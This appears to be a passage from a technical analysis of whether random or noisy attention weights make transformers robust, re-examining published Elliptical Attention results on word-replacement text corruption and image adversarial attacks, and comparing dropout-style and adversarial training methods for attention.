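The original baseline's 31.1 nats is two and a half times the re-run's figure, which suggests that the assumed 2.5% is wrong. If we extend a straight line through the re-run's results at 2.5% and 5%, the small model reaches the original rise in loss at a rate of about 6.8%, and the medium model at about 6.6%. Because these estimates are so close, it is plausible that Han and colleagues replaced around 7% of the words. However, a greedy search or a preference for content words could also raise the loss in both models by a similar factor.

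The random control has a smaller rise in loss per replaced word than even the re-run transformer. With 2.5% of words replaced, this advantage of 3.8 nats per replaced word reduces the control's average loss by 0.095 nats relative to the re-run, which almost offsets its 0.105-nat disadvantage on clean text. If the control's rise stayed at 8.5 nats per replaced word with more damage, it would overtake the re-run transformer at a replacement rate of about 3%, and at 5% its perplexity would be about 58, against 60.94. But the control has only one published score on damaged text, so this extrapolation is untested.

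### Whether the model has to predict "AAA"

Neither Govindarajan and colleagues nor Nielsen and colleagues say whether the inserted "AAA" tokens are among the words to be predicted. The simplest program would count them, because it would replace the words in the test text, slide the window along, and score whatever comes next. Excluding them would take an extra step, which neither group mentions.

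The size of the loss also suggests that "AAA" counts toward it. For a perfect predictor that knows which words are missing, removing a word makes the remaining text harder to predict only by taking away the information that word contained. Given the text before it, a word in this test set contains at most about 3.5 nats on average, the plain transformer's clean loss. A perfect predictor would therefore lose at most about 3.5 nats on the rest of the text for each missing word, but the re-run transformer lost 12.3. A real model can lose more than a perfect one because the junk token may also distort its predictions, but that effect would have to be large to push the loss to more than three times the maximum.

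If "AAA" counts toward the loss, the 12.3-nat rise is easy to explain. If the whole rise comes from the model's failure to predict "AAA", adding the 3.5 nats expected for the original word gives a loss of 15.9 nats on each "AAA", or a probability of about one in eight million. That is unsurprising for an odd word in a vocabulary of 268,000. This evidence is indirect, though, and the published descriptions don't settle whether "AAA" counts.

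The answer matters because a score that includes "AAA" favours less confident models. We can show the size of this effect by mixing any model's prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, giving the uniform part a weight of 1%. This raises clean perplexity by at most 1%, but guarantees "AAA" a probability of at least one in 26.8 million, which limits the loss on it to 17.1 nats. If the original plain transformer's rise of 31.1 nats per replaced word all came from predicting "AAA", this change would cut its contaminated perplexity from 74.56 to about 49. The plain transformer would then beat both MoM and Elliptical without predicting ordinary words any better.

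The same trick would not help the re-run transformer, which already gives "AAA" more probability than that. But a model that always gave "AAA" a probability of 2.5% would have a contaminated perplexity of about 35, plus any increase from the missing words' effect on its other predictions. Most of the rise from 34 to 46 could therefore come from poor prediction of "AAA" itself.

This also affects how to interpret the random control. Random weights shrink the attention scores, which may flatten the model's predictions and so give "AAA" a higher probability. If so, the control's low rise per replaced word is partly a side effect of the same flat predictions that hurt it on clean text. The larger models in the re-run fit this pattern, since they predict clean text better and lose more on each "AAA".

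### Did both groups run the same test?

If Nielsen and colleagues replaced words the same way the re-run did, the control and the plain transformer tie on contaminated text, and the claim that random weights protect a language model loses its main support. The stated rate and the shared code both suggest that they did.

Elliptical Attention's result fits this interpretation less well. The model would score 52.59 on text where ordinary attention scores 46.38, although it does better on clean text. It would also lose 19.9 nats per replaced word, far more than any model in the re-run. The method could have a real weakness, or Nielsen and colleagues could have used a harsher test than they describe, perhaps with a higher replacement rate. In the second case, a plain transformer might have scored much worse than 46.38 on their text, and the control could have a real advantage over it. The control's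 11% lead over Elliptical Attention is more reliable because they presumably tested both models on the same damaged text.

Someone could settle this with a small experiment by training the control and a plain transformer with the same code, testing both on the same damaged text at several replacement rates, and reporting the loss on "AAA" separately. Until someone does, 74.56 is not a usable baseline for the control, and the evidence that random weights help at all on this test is weak.

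### Elliptical Attention on images

Govindarajan and colleagues did retrain Elliptical Attention on images, using the smallest DeiT model and the attack code from the Elliptical Attention repository. The attacks include FGSM, which changes all pixels in one step along the gradient; PGD, which takes many smaller steps; and SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs on randomly altered images. The table shows top-1 accuracy in percent.

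| Test | Plain, original | Elliptical, original | Plain, re-run | Elliptical, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.23 | 72.36 | 72.50 | 71.53 |
| FGSM | 52.61 | 54.64 | 54.23 | 55.96 |
| PGD | 41.84 | 44.96 | 43.65 | 46.30 |
| SPSA | 48.34 | 56.55 | 47.17 | 57.96 |
| Auto Attack | 26.08 | 27.45 | 26.57 | 27.35 |

Elliptical Attention beats ordinary attention under all four attacks in both papers, by similar margins. On clean images, however, the original paper reports a gain of 0.13 points, while Govindarajan and colleagues find a loss of 0.97. That loss is larger than the usual variation between runs. When they trained the plain model three times with different seeds, its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.10 points. They conclude that Elliptical Attention improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

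The plain transformer's original 72.23% was also taken from earlier work. Nguyen and colleagues reported it for DeiT in 2022, with the same top-5 accuracy. Using the re-run instead, which got 72.50%, makes the random control look slightly worse on images as well. The control's 71.44% on clean images is then 1.06 points below ordinary attention instead of 0.79, and its 26.33% under Auto Attack is just below the plain model's score instead of just above it. Elliptical Attention got 71.53% on clean images in the re-run, almost the same as the control, so its estimated weights may be hardly better than random ones on clean images. These differences are small and come from separate training runs, so they can't rank the three models.

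The SPSA results are another reason to be careful with published settings. Nielsen and colleagues state a budget of 1/255 for this attack, while Govindarajan and colleagues, using the same public code, state 0.1, about 25 times as large. Yet the plain model's accuracy is nearly the same in both papers, 48.34% and 47.17%. Either the two groups measured the budget on different scales, or one of the stated values is not the one used in the attack.

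## Why random weights could limit the damage, and why they cost accuracy

Even if random weights don't beat ordinary attention on the Word Swap test, the control lost less accuracy per replaced word than any other model, and it did worst on clean text. Random weights both shrink an attention score and add noise to it. Either change could limit the damage from a junk token. Training can compensate for the shrinkage but not for noise that changes on every pass, so the noise is the more likely cause of the lower accuracy on clean text.

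### Smaller scores with noise on top

A dot product is a sum of $D$ contributions $a_c=q_ck_c$, one from each coordinate, and the control multiplies each contribution by a random weight. Nielsen and colleagues don't work out what this does to the score, but it follows from how they define the weights. Before the division by the largest, each weight $u_c$ is uniform between 0 and 1, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, so

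$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c u_ca_c\Big]=\frac{1}{2}\sum_c a_c,\qquad \mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_c u_ca_c\Big]=\frac{1}{12}\sum_c a_c^2.$$

Dividing by the largest weight raises the average factor from 0.5 to 0.53 for $D=16$. The variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_c m_ca_c\Big]=\frac{D+2}{12D}\sum_c a_c^2-\frac{1}{4D^2}\Big(\sum_c a_c\Big)^2.$$

The attention score is the dot product divided by $\sqrt{D}$, so its variance is this figure divided by $D$.

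The average depends on the sum of the coordinates' contributions, while the noise depends mostly on the sum of their squares. Two tokens with the same ordinary score can therefore have very different amounts of noise. In a head with 16 coordinates, for example, a score of 4 means a dot product of 16, and many different sets of contributions add up to 16.

| Contributions to the dot product | Ordinary score | Average score with random weights | Standard deviation |
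|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen of 1 | 4 | 2.1 | 0.28 |
| Twelve of 3, four of −5 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.10 |
| One of 16, fifteen of 0 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.22 |

A match between a query and a key is fairly reliable if many coordinates contribute to it in the same direction, but unreliable if it depends on one coordinate or if large contributions cancel. So the image model's larger heads reduce the relative noise only if the extra coordinates mostly contribute in the same direction.

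The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Each coordinate $c$ contributes $q_c(k_{jc}-k_{lc})$ to the difference between the scores of tokens $j$ and $l$. If every token in the sequence shares the same random weights, as in Elliptical Attention, the noise can't give different scores to two tokens with identical keys. It changes the difference between two scores only through the coordinates in which the tokens' keys differ.

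### When flatter attention helps

Ignoring the noise, suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 1 and 1. The first gets 0.91 of the attention and the other two get 0.045 each. Multiplying the scores by 0.53 gives 2.1, 0.53 and 0.53, which lowers the first token's share to 0.71 and raises the other two to 0.145 each.

Flatter weights reduce accuracy when the favoured token is the right one. For example, if its value is 10, which is also the correct output, and the other two values are 4, ordinary attention gives 9.5 and the flatter version gives 8.3. The error on this clean input rises from 0.5 to 1.7.

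Now suppose that corruption adds 30 to one token's value and leaves the keys alone.

| Corrupted token | Shift in output, ordinary | Shift in output, scores × 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| The favoured token | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| One of the other two | 1.4 | 4.3 |

Flatter attention reduces the harm if the corrupted token had a large attention weight, but triples it if the token had a small one. If each token is equally likely to be corrupted, the average shift is 10 with or without flattening, because the attention weights sum to one. The root-mean-square shift, which counts large errors more heavily, falls from 15.8 to 12.8. So flattening replaces a few large errors with more frequent small ones. This can help overall, because a large error is more likely to change the model's prediction.

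"AAA" has its own key as well as its own value, so its effect also depends on the score it gets. Shrinking all scores lowers a token's attention whenever its score is above the attention-weighted average of the scores. A 256-token window with 2.5% of its words replaced contains about six "AAA" tokens, and completely flat attention would give them 2.5% of the total. Shrinking the scores therefore protects the model if "AAA" normally gets much more attention than that, but harms it if the model has learned to give odd tokens little attention. Nielsen and colleagues don't report how much attention "AAA" receives, although it would be easy to measure.

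### The error bound in the Elliptical Attention paper

Nielsen and colleagues have a mathematical argument that small weights make attention robust. It concerns an error $\epsilon$ in the query. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{D}$, as they do, the attention weight $w_j$ on token $j$ changes with coordinate $c$ of the query at the rate

$$\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial q_c}=m_c\,w_j\Big(k_{jc}-\sum_s w_sk_{sc}\Big).$$

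The weight $m_c$ appears as a factor in front, so a small weight seems to dampen any error in that coordinate. The proof then replaces everything after $m_c$ with an upper limit $\kappa_{jc}$ that depends only on the keys, and adds up the effects on the output $h$. The result is their Proposition 1:

$$\|h(q+\epsilon)-h(q)\|\le\|\epsilon\|\sum_j\|v_j\|\sqrt{\sum_c\kappa_{jc}^2m_c^2}.$$

Ordinary attention has $m_c=1$ for every $c$, and Elliptical Attention has $m_c\le 1$, so Elliptical Attention's bound is never higher than ordinary attention's for the same keys and values.

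The weights can lower the bound without carrying any information. For the control, the average of $m_c^2$ is $(D+2)/(3D)$, or 0.375 with 16 coordinates, which lowers the bound by at least 38% on average, whatever the keys are. A constant weight of 0.53 lowers it by 47%. If every weight is zero, the bound is zero, because attention ignores the query and averages all the values. Errors in the query then have no effect, but attention can't pick out relevant words.

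The bound is also a poor guide to the error at any particular query. Take a head with one coordinate, a query of 4, and keys of 1, 0.25 and 0.25, which again gives scores of 4, 1 and 1. If the query changes slightly, the favoured token's attention changes at a rate of 0.062 per unit. A weight of 0.53 shrinks the scores and raises this rate by a third, to 0.082, although it nearly halves the bound. The rate rises because the token's attention was already close to its maximum, where the softmax is almost flat, and the smaller scores move it to a steeper part of the curve. The greatest sensitivity over all possible queries falls in proportion to the weight, but a trained network may seldom meet the query that produces it.

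A replaced word causes a different kind of error anyway. It changes a key and a value in the context, while in the first layer the queries of the later words stay intact. In the appendix, Nielsen and colleagues extend the bound to noise in all three vectors, and there it takes the form

$$\|h_\epsilon-h\|\le(1+\text{a term that shrinks with }M)\,\|\bar\epsilon\|,$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the largest of the query, key and value errors. The 1 comes from the values. If every value shifts by the same vector, the output shifts by that vector too, and no choice of weights can prevent it.

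The paper's mean-scaled version of Elliptical Attention is a partial test of whether shrinkage matters. Its weights average 1, so some are larger than 1. If all the $\kappa_{jc}$ are equal, its bound is at least as high as that of ordinary attention, because numbers that average 1 have a root mean square of at least 1. Yet its perplexity on contaminated text is within 0.2 of the usual version's, so the usual version's smaller bound doesn't seem to have made it more robust.

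On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, shrinkage may even increase error. The mean-scaled version has an error score of 72.28, almost equal to plain DeiT's 72.21, while the usual version and the random control both do worse. Most of the control's disadvantage there might therefore come from dividing by the largest weight rather than from randomness. This is only weak evidence, because the models were trained separately and the differences between them are small.

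### What training can undo

The calculations so far compare attention with and without random weights for the same queries and keys. But Nielsen and colleagues trained the control from scratch, so it could have learned different queries and keys.

If the only change is a constant factor of 0.53, training can cancel it by making the queries 1.88 times as long, or the queries and keys 1.37 times as long each. The scores, and therefore the accuracy and sensitivity to junk, are then the same as a plain transformer's. Proposition 1 doesn't show this, because longer keys raise $\kappa_{jc}$. Training might not cancel the factor completely, since the smaller scores also change its starting point and speed. Still, a constant factor should do little harm on clean text. The mean-scaled variant's clean perplexity is almost identical to the usual version's, which supports this.

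Making the queries 1.88 times as long restores the average score but also makes the noise 1.88 times as large, so the ratio of noise to average score stays the same. In the three-token example, the favoured token has a lead of 3 over the others. If all 16 coordinates contribute equally to that lead, it now has a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the whole lead comes from one coordinate, the standard deviation is 1.7, and the lead can fall anywhere between 0 and 5.6.

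A network can reduce the relative noise by spreading each match over more coordinates. The standard deviation is 57% of the average lead with one coordinate, 28% with four equal ones, and 13% with all sixteen. But the head can then compare fewer features. A head with 16 coordinates that uses four for every feature can compare only four features, while a plain transformer could compare sixteen. This would explain why random weights seem to reduce the text model's accuracy more than that of the image model, whose heads are larger. However, nobody has checked whether the control's heads became more redundant, and the two models differ in many other ways.

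All of this assumes that the weights change on every pass, which Nielsen and colleagues don't specify for the control. They do say that they use Elliptical Attention in both training and inference. If the control is also used in both, with new random weights on each pass, the noise hurts its performance on clean data in two ways. The network has to learn a less efficient representation, and each prediction still contains any noise the network couldn't average out.

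### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

There is an older and more general reason to expect that training with noise makes a network less sensitive. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered a network that receives a fresh random vector on top of its input each time it sees a training example. The noise has mean zero and a small variance $\eta^2$ in each coordinate, independent of the others. He expanded the network's output in powers of the noise and averaged the squared error. To order $\eta^2$, training with noise has the same solution as training without noise on

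$$\tilde E=E+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{k,i}\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right],$$

where $E$ is the ordinary error and $y_k$ are the outputs. The extra term penalises steep responses to the input. The expansion also produces a term with second derivatives, but this disappears at the solution if the network is flexible enough, because its outputs then match the average target.

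A model with a single weight, $y=wx$, shows how training with noise can reduce error on noisy inputs but increase it on clean ones. Suppose the correct output is always $2x$, the inputs have a mean square of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The average squared error in training is then $(w-2)^2+0.25w^2$, which is lowest at $w=1.6$. Trained without noise, the model would learn $w=2$ and make no error on clean inputs. The smaller weight raises the clean error to 0.16 but lowers the error on noisy inputs from 1.00 to 0.80.

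Bishop derived a similar penalty for the cross-entropy loss that classifiers use. This version divides each squared slope by $y_k(1-y_k)$, so the same slope adds more to the penalty when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1.

Random attention weights fit this theory only loosely. The noise multiplies terms inside every layer, and it isn't small: each weight has a standard deviation of 0.30 around its average of 0.53. Bishop's expansion can nevertheless be repeated with the attention weights in place of the inputs, a case he didn't consider. It gives a penalty of roughly

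$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k,c}\mathrm{Var}(m_c)\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial m_c}\right)^2$$

for the squared error. The penalty is high when one coordinate of one head has a large effect on the output, so it pushes the network towards the same redundancy as before.

But the penalty applies to dependence on single coordinates, while the Word Swap test replaces whole tokens. A network could spread its matches evenly over all 16 coordinates and still give 90% of its attention to one token, which might be "AAA". The mathematics doesn't settle whether robustness to random weights carries over to robustness to junk words, so this has to be tested.

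The noise may also bring back some of the flattening that training had undone. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, studied a network with one hidden layer, whose units respond to their input along an S-shaped curve, and a linear output. For Gaussian input noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a curve of a suitable form, they proved that the network's average output equals its noise-free output with every hidden unit's weight vector $w$ and threshold divided by

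$$\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\|w\|^2}.$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, a weight vector of length 1 shrinks by 0.5% and one of length 10 by 29%. Averaging over noise has the same effect as making the steepest units less steep. Reed and colleagues confirmed this on a network with three hidden units. The rescaled version took a few seconds to compute, while averaging over 2,000 noisy samples per point took about 20 hours on a personal computer of the time.

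The attention a token receives is also an S-shaped function of its lead over the others, so something similar happens there. If longer queries restore the average lead of 3 in the example, the favoured token still gets only 0.82 of the attention on average when the lead comes from one coordinate. When all 16 coordinates contribute equally, it gets 0.90, close to the 0.91 of ordinary attention. Redrawn random weights therefore flatten attention mainly where a match depends on few coordinates, which a constant factor can't do. This selective flattening could explain both the smaller loss per "AAA" and the worse predictions on clean text, though the smaller loss might just reflect a higher probability for "AAA" itself.

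### Limiting attention without randomness

If random weights help by keeping any one token from dominating, a deterministic limit should help as well. Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Attention Matters*, tested five types of attention in small image transformers. One of them, doubly stochastic attention, has such a limit and is deterministic despite its name. In ordinary attention, the weights each token gives out sum to one, but the weights a token receives can sum to far more. If all three tokens in the example gave 0.91 of their attention to the first, it would receive a total of about 2.7. Doubly stochastic attention alternately rescales the rows and columns of the attention matrix until the weights each token receives also sum to about one.

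After the models had trained on clean images, Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues tested them on images with artificial fog. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Attention | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 fog | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 fog | Imagenette clean | Imagenette fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
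| Softmax (ordinary) | 88.6 | 67.0 | 65 | 33.5 | 77 | 63 |
| Linear | 89.1 | 68.0 | 55 | 21.5 | 76 | 58 |
| Sigmoid | 87.3 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 24 | 68 | 49 |
| Cosine | 88.9 | 64.0 | 62 | 32 | 75.2 | 56 |
| Doubly stochastic | 88.0 | 67.2 | 59.2 | 29 | 75.3 | 63.5 |

Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues conclude that doubly stochastic attention is the most robust type, but it had the highest accuracy in fog only on Imagenette, by half a point. On CIFAR-10 it kept the largest share of its clean accuracy in fog, 76.4%, but linear attention kept 76.3% and was more accurate both with and without fog. On CIFAR-100, doubly stochastic attention kept a smaller share than ordinary attention (49.0% against 51.5%) and was 4.5 points less accurate in fog.

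It does better when the training images are foggy too. It then beats ordinary attention on foggy test images by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points on Imagenette, but loses by 3.5 points on CIFAR-100. Each result comes from a single training run, and the models differ in learning rate, number of heads and sometimes width, because Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues tuned each type separately. Under these conditions, a difference of a point or less is not evidence that either type is better.

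Fog affects every patch, so it is also a hard test for any method that limits the influence of individual tokens. A fairer test would replace only a few patches with junk.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Three versions of the text model, identical apart from $M$, would show which part of the change matters.

| Weights | What they add to a plain transformer |
|---|---|
| Constant, all 0.53 | Smaller scores |
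| Random, drawn once before training | Smaller scores and unequal coordinates |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | Smaller scores, unequal coordinates and noise |

If training can undo a constant factor, the first version should match the plain transformer, with a perplexity near 34 on clean text and a similar loss per replaced word. The second should do slightly worse on clean text, since a few coordinates with weights close to zero are hard to recover. If noise causes the control's behaviour, only the third should reach a perplexity of about 38 on clean text and lose less for each word replaced with "AAA". If the second version does the same, noise isn't needed to explain the published result.

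One variant of the third version would scale the redrawn weights to an average of 1, which would keep the noise but remove the average shrinkage. Another would replace the random weights with a constant 0.53 after training, to show how much of the effect the network retains without the noise. If the network stays robust and regains some accuracy on clean data, it would be better to use the noise only during training.

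The experiment that needs the least compute is to multiply all the attention scores in an ordinary trained transformer by 0.53 and run it on clean and contaminated text. Since the network isn't retrained to compensate, any change in the loss per "AAA" comes directly from flatter attention.

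## Dropping or disturbing attention only during training

Many methods, like ordinary dropout, are random only during training. The trained network is deterministic and is sometimes more accurate on clean data than one trained without noise.

The one-weight example for Bishop's theory, where noise shrank the learned weight from the correct value of 2 to 1.6, shows why. Suppose the training set is small and unrepresentative, so the model would learn 2.4 without noise. The same noise shrinks this to 1.92, and the squared error on clean inputs falls from 0.16 to 0.006. If the noise stayed on in use, the error would be 0.93. So noise in training can improve clean accuracy if the network would otherwise overfit, meaning it would learn accidents of its training data, but much of the benefit depends on turning the noise off after training.

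A deterministic network is also easier to test, because Auto Attack's standard settings suit it.

### Random gaps in the attacks used for training

Adversarial training is the usual way to make an image classifier resist attacks. At each training step, an algorithm attacks the current network, and the network learns from the attacked images. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) built these attacks with ten steps of PGD, each moving a pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, with the total change limited to 8/255. They weakened the attacks at random in two ways.

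Attention Random Dropping (ARD) changes the gradient that the attack follows. A transformer block adds the output of its attention, $A(z)$, to its input $z$, so the gradient can flow back through the attention or around it. ARD multiplies the attention part by a random switch $u$:

$$\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z}=u\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial z}+1,\qquad u=0\text{ with probability }p,\text{ otherwise }1.$$

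The network's own computation stays the same, but the attack misses some of the ways one patch influences another, so it finds worse directions.

Before each attack step, Perturbation Random Masking (PRM) erases the changes made so far to a random share $k$ of the patches. If $k=1$, every step starts from the clean image, so no pixel changes by more than 2/255, a quarter of the budget.

Both $p$ and $k$ start at 1 and fall steadily to 0 over the first 5 to 20 of 40 training epochs. After that, the network gets ordinary adversarial training at full strength. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for six of the ten models, all of which were pretrained on clean ImageNet photographs.

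| Model | Clean: neither | Clean: ARD | Clean: PRM | Clean: both | Auto Attack: neither | Auto Attack: ARD | Auto Attack: PRM | Auto Attack: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 83.16 | 84.21 | 84.31 | 84.90 | 49.06 | 49.65 | 50.01 | 50.03 |
| DeiT-Ti | 75.46 | 77.95 | 79.09 | 79.60 | 43.62 | 45.45 | 45.68 | 45.99 |
| DeiT-S | 81.43 | 81.76 | 83.02 | 83.04 | 47.40 | 47.55 | 48.27 | 48.34 |
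| Swin-S | 79.34 | 82.07 | 84.24 | 84.46 | 44.88 | 46.04 | 46.01 | 46.17 |
| Swin-B | 83.36 | 81.24 | 84.07 | 84.16 | 46.89 | 44.38 | 47.25 | 47.50 |
| ConViT-S | 54.03 | 84.06 | 84.05 | 84.32 | 30.60 | 48.71 | 48.72 | 48.85 |

The very large gain for ConViT-S, and similar ones for the other two ConViT models, come from fixing training runs that had gone wrong. The smallest ConViT reaches only 53% clean accuracy with the standard recipe, but it reaches 78% without ARD or PRM when Mo and colleagues switch to the TRADES loss and simpler data augmentation.

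For the other seven models, using both methods raises clean accuracy by 0.8 to 5.1 points and accuracy under Auto Attack by 0.6 to 2.4 points, and the clean gain is larger in every case. Most of the improvement comes from PRM. ARD, the method that involves attention, contributes little here. Adding it to PRM raises accuracy under attack by at most 0.4 points, and using it alone makes Swin-B worse on both measures. Most of the robustness comes from adversarial training itself, which already gives ViT-B 49% accuracy under attack.

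On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and only ten epochs of adversarial training, the two methods together raise ViT-B's clean accuracy from 62.34% to 69.10% and its accuracy under Auto Attack from 28.81% to 34.62%. Swin-B gains only about one point on clean images and 0.7 under attack. The results on Imagenette also favour the combination, but they are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a test set of 500 images, too few for differences of one or two points to mean much.

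Mo and colleagues tried four warm-up lengths for each model and method and kept the best, an advantage the baseline didn't have. This probably inflates the smallest gains. It can't account for all of them, because with TRADES they fixed the warm-up at ten epochs and still gained 1.5 points on clean images and 0.8 under attack for DeiT-Ti, and 1.3 and 0.6 for Swin-Ti. (Their results with a further loss, MART, are less reliable, since DeiT-Ti and ConViT-Ti have identical scores on all five CIFAR-10 tests.)

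It is harder to tell whether the randomness itself matters. ARD and PRM also make the attacks weak at first and stronger later, and a network may learn better from that gradual start alone. A deterministic warm-up that raises the attack budget from 0 to 8/255 over the same epochs would control for this. The published comparison doesn't include one, so it is clearer evidence for a gradual start than for random masks.

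Randomness may also stabilise fast adversarial training, which saves computation by building each attack in a single gradient step. This method can fail suddenly when the network learns to resist that attack but no other. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that dropping random patches and applying dropout to attention each made this training more stable. Of the two, only dropping patches also reduced computation.

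### Random or worst-case noise in the attention scores

Adversarial training can also target the attention scores directly, which allows a comparison between random noise and noise chosen to harm the model's predictions. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) made this comparison on ten text tasks in *Attention Meets Perturbations*. Their models use a recurrent network rather than a transformer. The network reads the text word by word in both directions and produces one attention score per word.

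At each training step, the network learns from the ordinary scores and from a disturbed copy, with equal weight on the two losses. One version adds random noise to the scores. The worst-case version adds

$$r=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the disturbance. A refined version, Attention iAT, builds the harmful disturbance from the differences between the words' scores.

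Kitada and Iyatomi also measured interpretability, because people often read attention weights as a guide to which words mattered. They computed the correlation between these weights and another measure of importance, based on how strongly the output responds to each word. The table shows half of the tasks, with performance in percent (F1 for the two sentiment tasks and SNLI, accuracy for the others).

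| Task | Performance: no noise | Random | Worst-case | iAT | Correlation: no noise | Random | Worst-case | iAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment) | 79.27 | 81.90 | 81.72 | 82.20 | 0.652 | 0.531 | 0.852 | 0.876 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 88.77 | 89.79 | 90.00 | 90.21 | 0.788 | 0.628 | 0.819 | 0.861 |
| CNN news (questions) | 64.95 | 65.78 | 65.93 | 66.17 | 0.765 | 0.614 | 0.771 | 0.784 |
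| bAbI task 2 (questions) | 45.10 | 80.60 | 82.30 | 85.40 | 0.459 | 0.584 | 0.632 | 0.710 |
| SNLI (inference) | 78.64 | 79.23 | 79.19 | 79.32 | 0.764 | 0.569 | 0.792 | 0.818 |

Random noise improved performance on all ten tasks. On all but one, which every model solved almost perfectly, it achieved about two thirds to nine tenths of iAT's gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from disturbing the scores in any direction, and choosing the direction added little. The jump on bAbI task 2 looks like another rescue, because adversarial noise on the word vectors also raised that score to almost 80%.

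The choice of noise affected interpretability much more. Random noise lowered the correlation on eight of the ten tasks, while iAT raised it on all ten. Kitada and Iyatomi suspect that random noise smooths the network's response around the training examples, so that the gradients no longer identify the important words. If so, the attention weights may be as good a guide as before, and only the gradients have become a worse one. The correlation alone can't show whether the weights or the gradients got worse.

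The main comparison uses only clean text, despite the word "robust" in the paper's subtitle. It shows that random noise in attention can improve clean performance, but it doesn't test whether the noise helps on corrupted or attacked text. In addition, $\epsilon$ was tuned on validation data for the adversarial versions, while the noise-free baseline had no equivalent setting to tune.

### Dropout designed for attention

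Dropout is the most common form of training noise in attention. After the softmax, it sets each attention weight to zero with probability $p$ and divides the remaining weights by $1-p$ (*Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, 2026).

After such a step, the weights no longer sum to one. In "the cat slept", the weights were 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. With $p=0.3$, dropping "cat" leaves 0.13 and 0.35, which sum to 0.48. *DropKey* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2022) instead sets the scores of randomly chosen keys to minus infinity before the softmax, with a separate draw for each query. If "cat" is dropped, "the" gets 0.27 and "slept" gets 0.73. Because the other tokens take over the share of a dropped high-weight token, DropKey flattens attention on average, much as smaller scores do.

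Li and colleagues tested this on images with random patches missing, a form of contamination. The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100 for two versions of T2T, an image transformer, with a drop rate of 0.3.

| Model | Training | Clean | 30% missing | 50% missing | 70% missing | 90% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2T-19 | No dropout | 78.4 | 75.6 | 73.1 | 65.1 | 28.2 |
| T2T-19 | Ordinary dropout | 78.5 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 66.0 | 30.2 |
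| T2T-19 | DropKey | 80.1 | 78.2 | 75.8 | 68.7 | 32.7 |
| T2T-24 | No dropout | 77.8 | 75.2 | 72.7 | 63.5 | 23.7 |
| T2T-24 | Ordinary dropout | 78.2 | 75.7 | 72.8 | 65.3 | 27.9 |
| T2T-24 | DropKey | 79.3 | 78.0 | 74.3 | 66.9 | 29.7 |

DropKey is best in every column, so here training noise improved both clean and robust performance. With half the patches missing, it leads no dropout by 2.7 points for T2T-19 and 1.6 for T2T-24, but it already had most of that lead on clean images. The lead grows substantially beyond the clean gain only when 70% or more of the image is missing. The test also suits DropKey unusually well, because a missing patch is very similar to a dropped key. Results might differ for fog or an adversarial attack.

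Switching the noise off after training brings only part of DropKey's gain. DropKey trains the network with flattened attention, which becomes sharper when the dropping stops. T2T-19 scores 79.3% with the dropping switched off and 80.1% after Li and colleagues fine-tune it without noise. Ordinary dropout gets 78.5%, so half of DropKey's lead comes from the fine-tuning. Averaging the attention weights over 6,000 random draws gives 80.2% but is far too slow for normal use.

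DropKey's clean gains are smaller on ImageNet, as we would expect if it mainly prevents overfitting. At the better of two drop rates, it improves four models by 0.14 to 0.38 points.

A newer comparison makes even these gains look less dependable. In *Explicit Dropout*, Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026) trained a seven-layer image transformer on CIFAR-10. It reached 85.14% accuracy without dropout on attention, 85.45% with DropKey, and 85.24% with DropAttention, an older method that drops attention weights and rescales the rest to sum to one. The error margins are 0.4 to 0.75 points, so the three results are indistinguishable. The network was smaller than in the earlier experiment, and CIFAR-10 is an easier task than CIFAR-100. The comparison doesn't refute the earlier result, but it shows that dropping attention at random doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

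Agrawal and colleagues also replaced the random masks with a deterministic penalty on the average change that dropout would cause, based on the same idea as Bishop's result. With this penalty on the feed-forward layers alone, accuracy was 86.14%. Adding it to the values gave 86.38%, but adding it to the queries or keys gave only about 84%. The two-point loss fits the idea that making attention scores insensitive to noise lowers accuracy even when the model is used without noise, though a weaker penalty might have lowered it less.

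Neither of these results concerns damaged inputs. *AttentionDrop* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2025) does report accuracy under attack. Its method randomly sets some of each query's highest attention scores to zero during training. Compared with ordinary dropout on CIFAR-10, it raises clean accuracy from 93.5% to 94.5% and accuracy under PGD from 43.1% to 47.2%. But the paper describes no adversarial training, and 43% would be remarkably high for an ordinary network at a budget of 8/255. Plain DeiT fell to 28% at an eighth of that budget, though on ImageNet, which is a harder task. The paper doesn't give the number of attack steps, so the most likely explanation is a weak attack, and the 4-point gain needs testing with AutoAttack before anyone relies on it.

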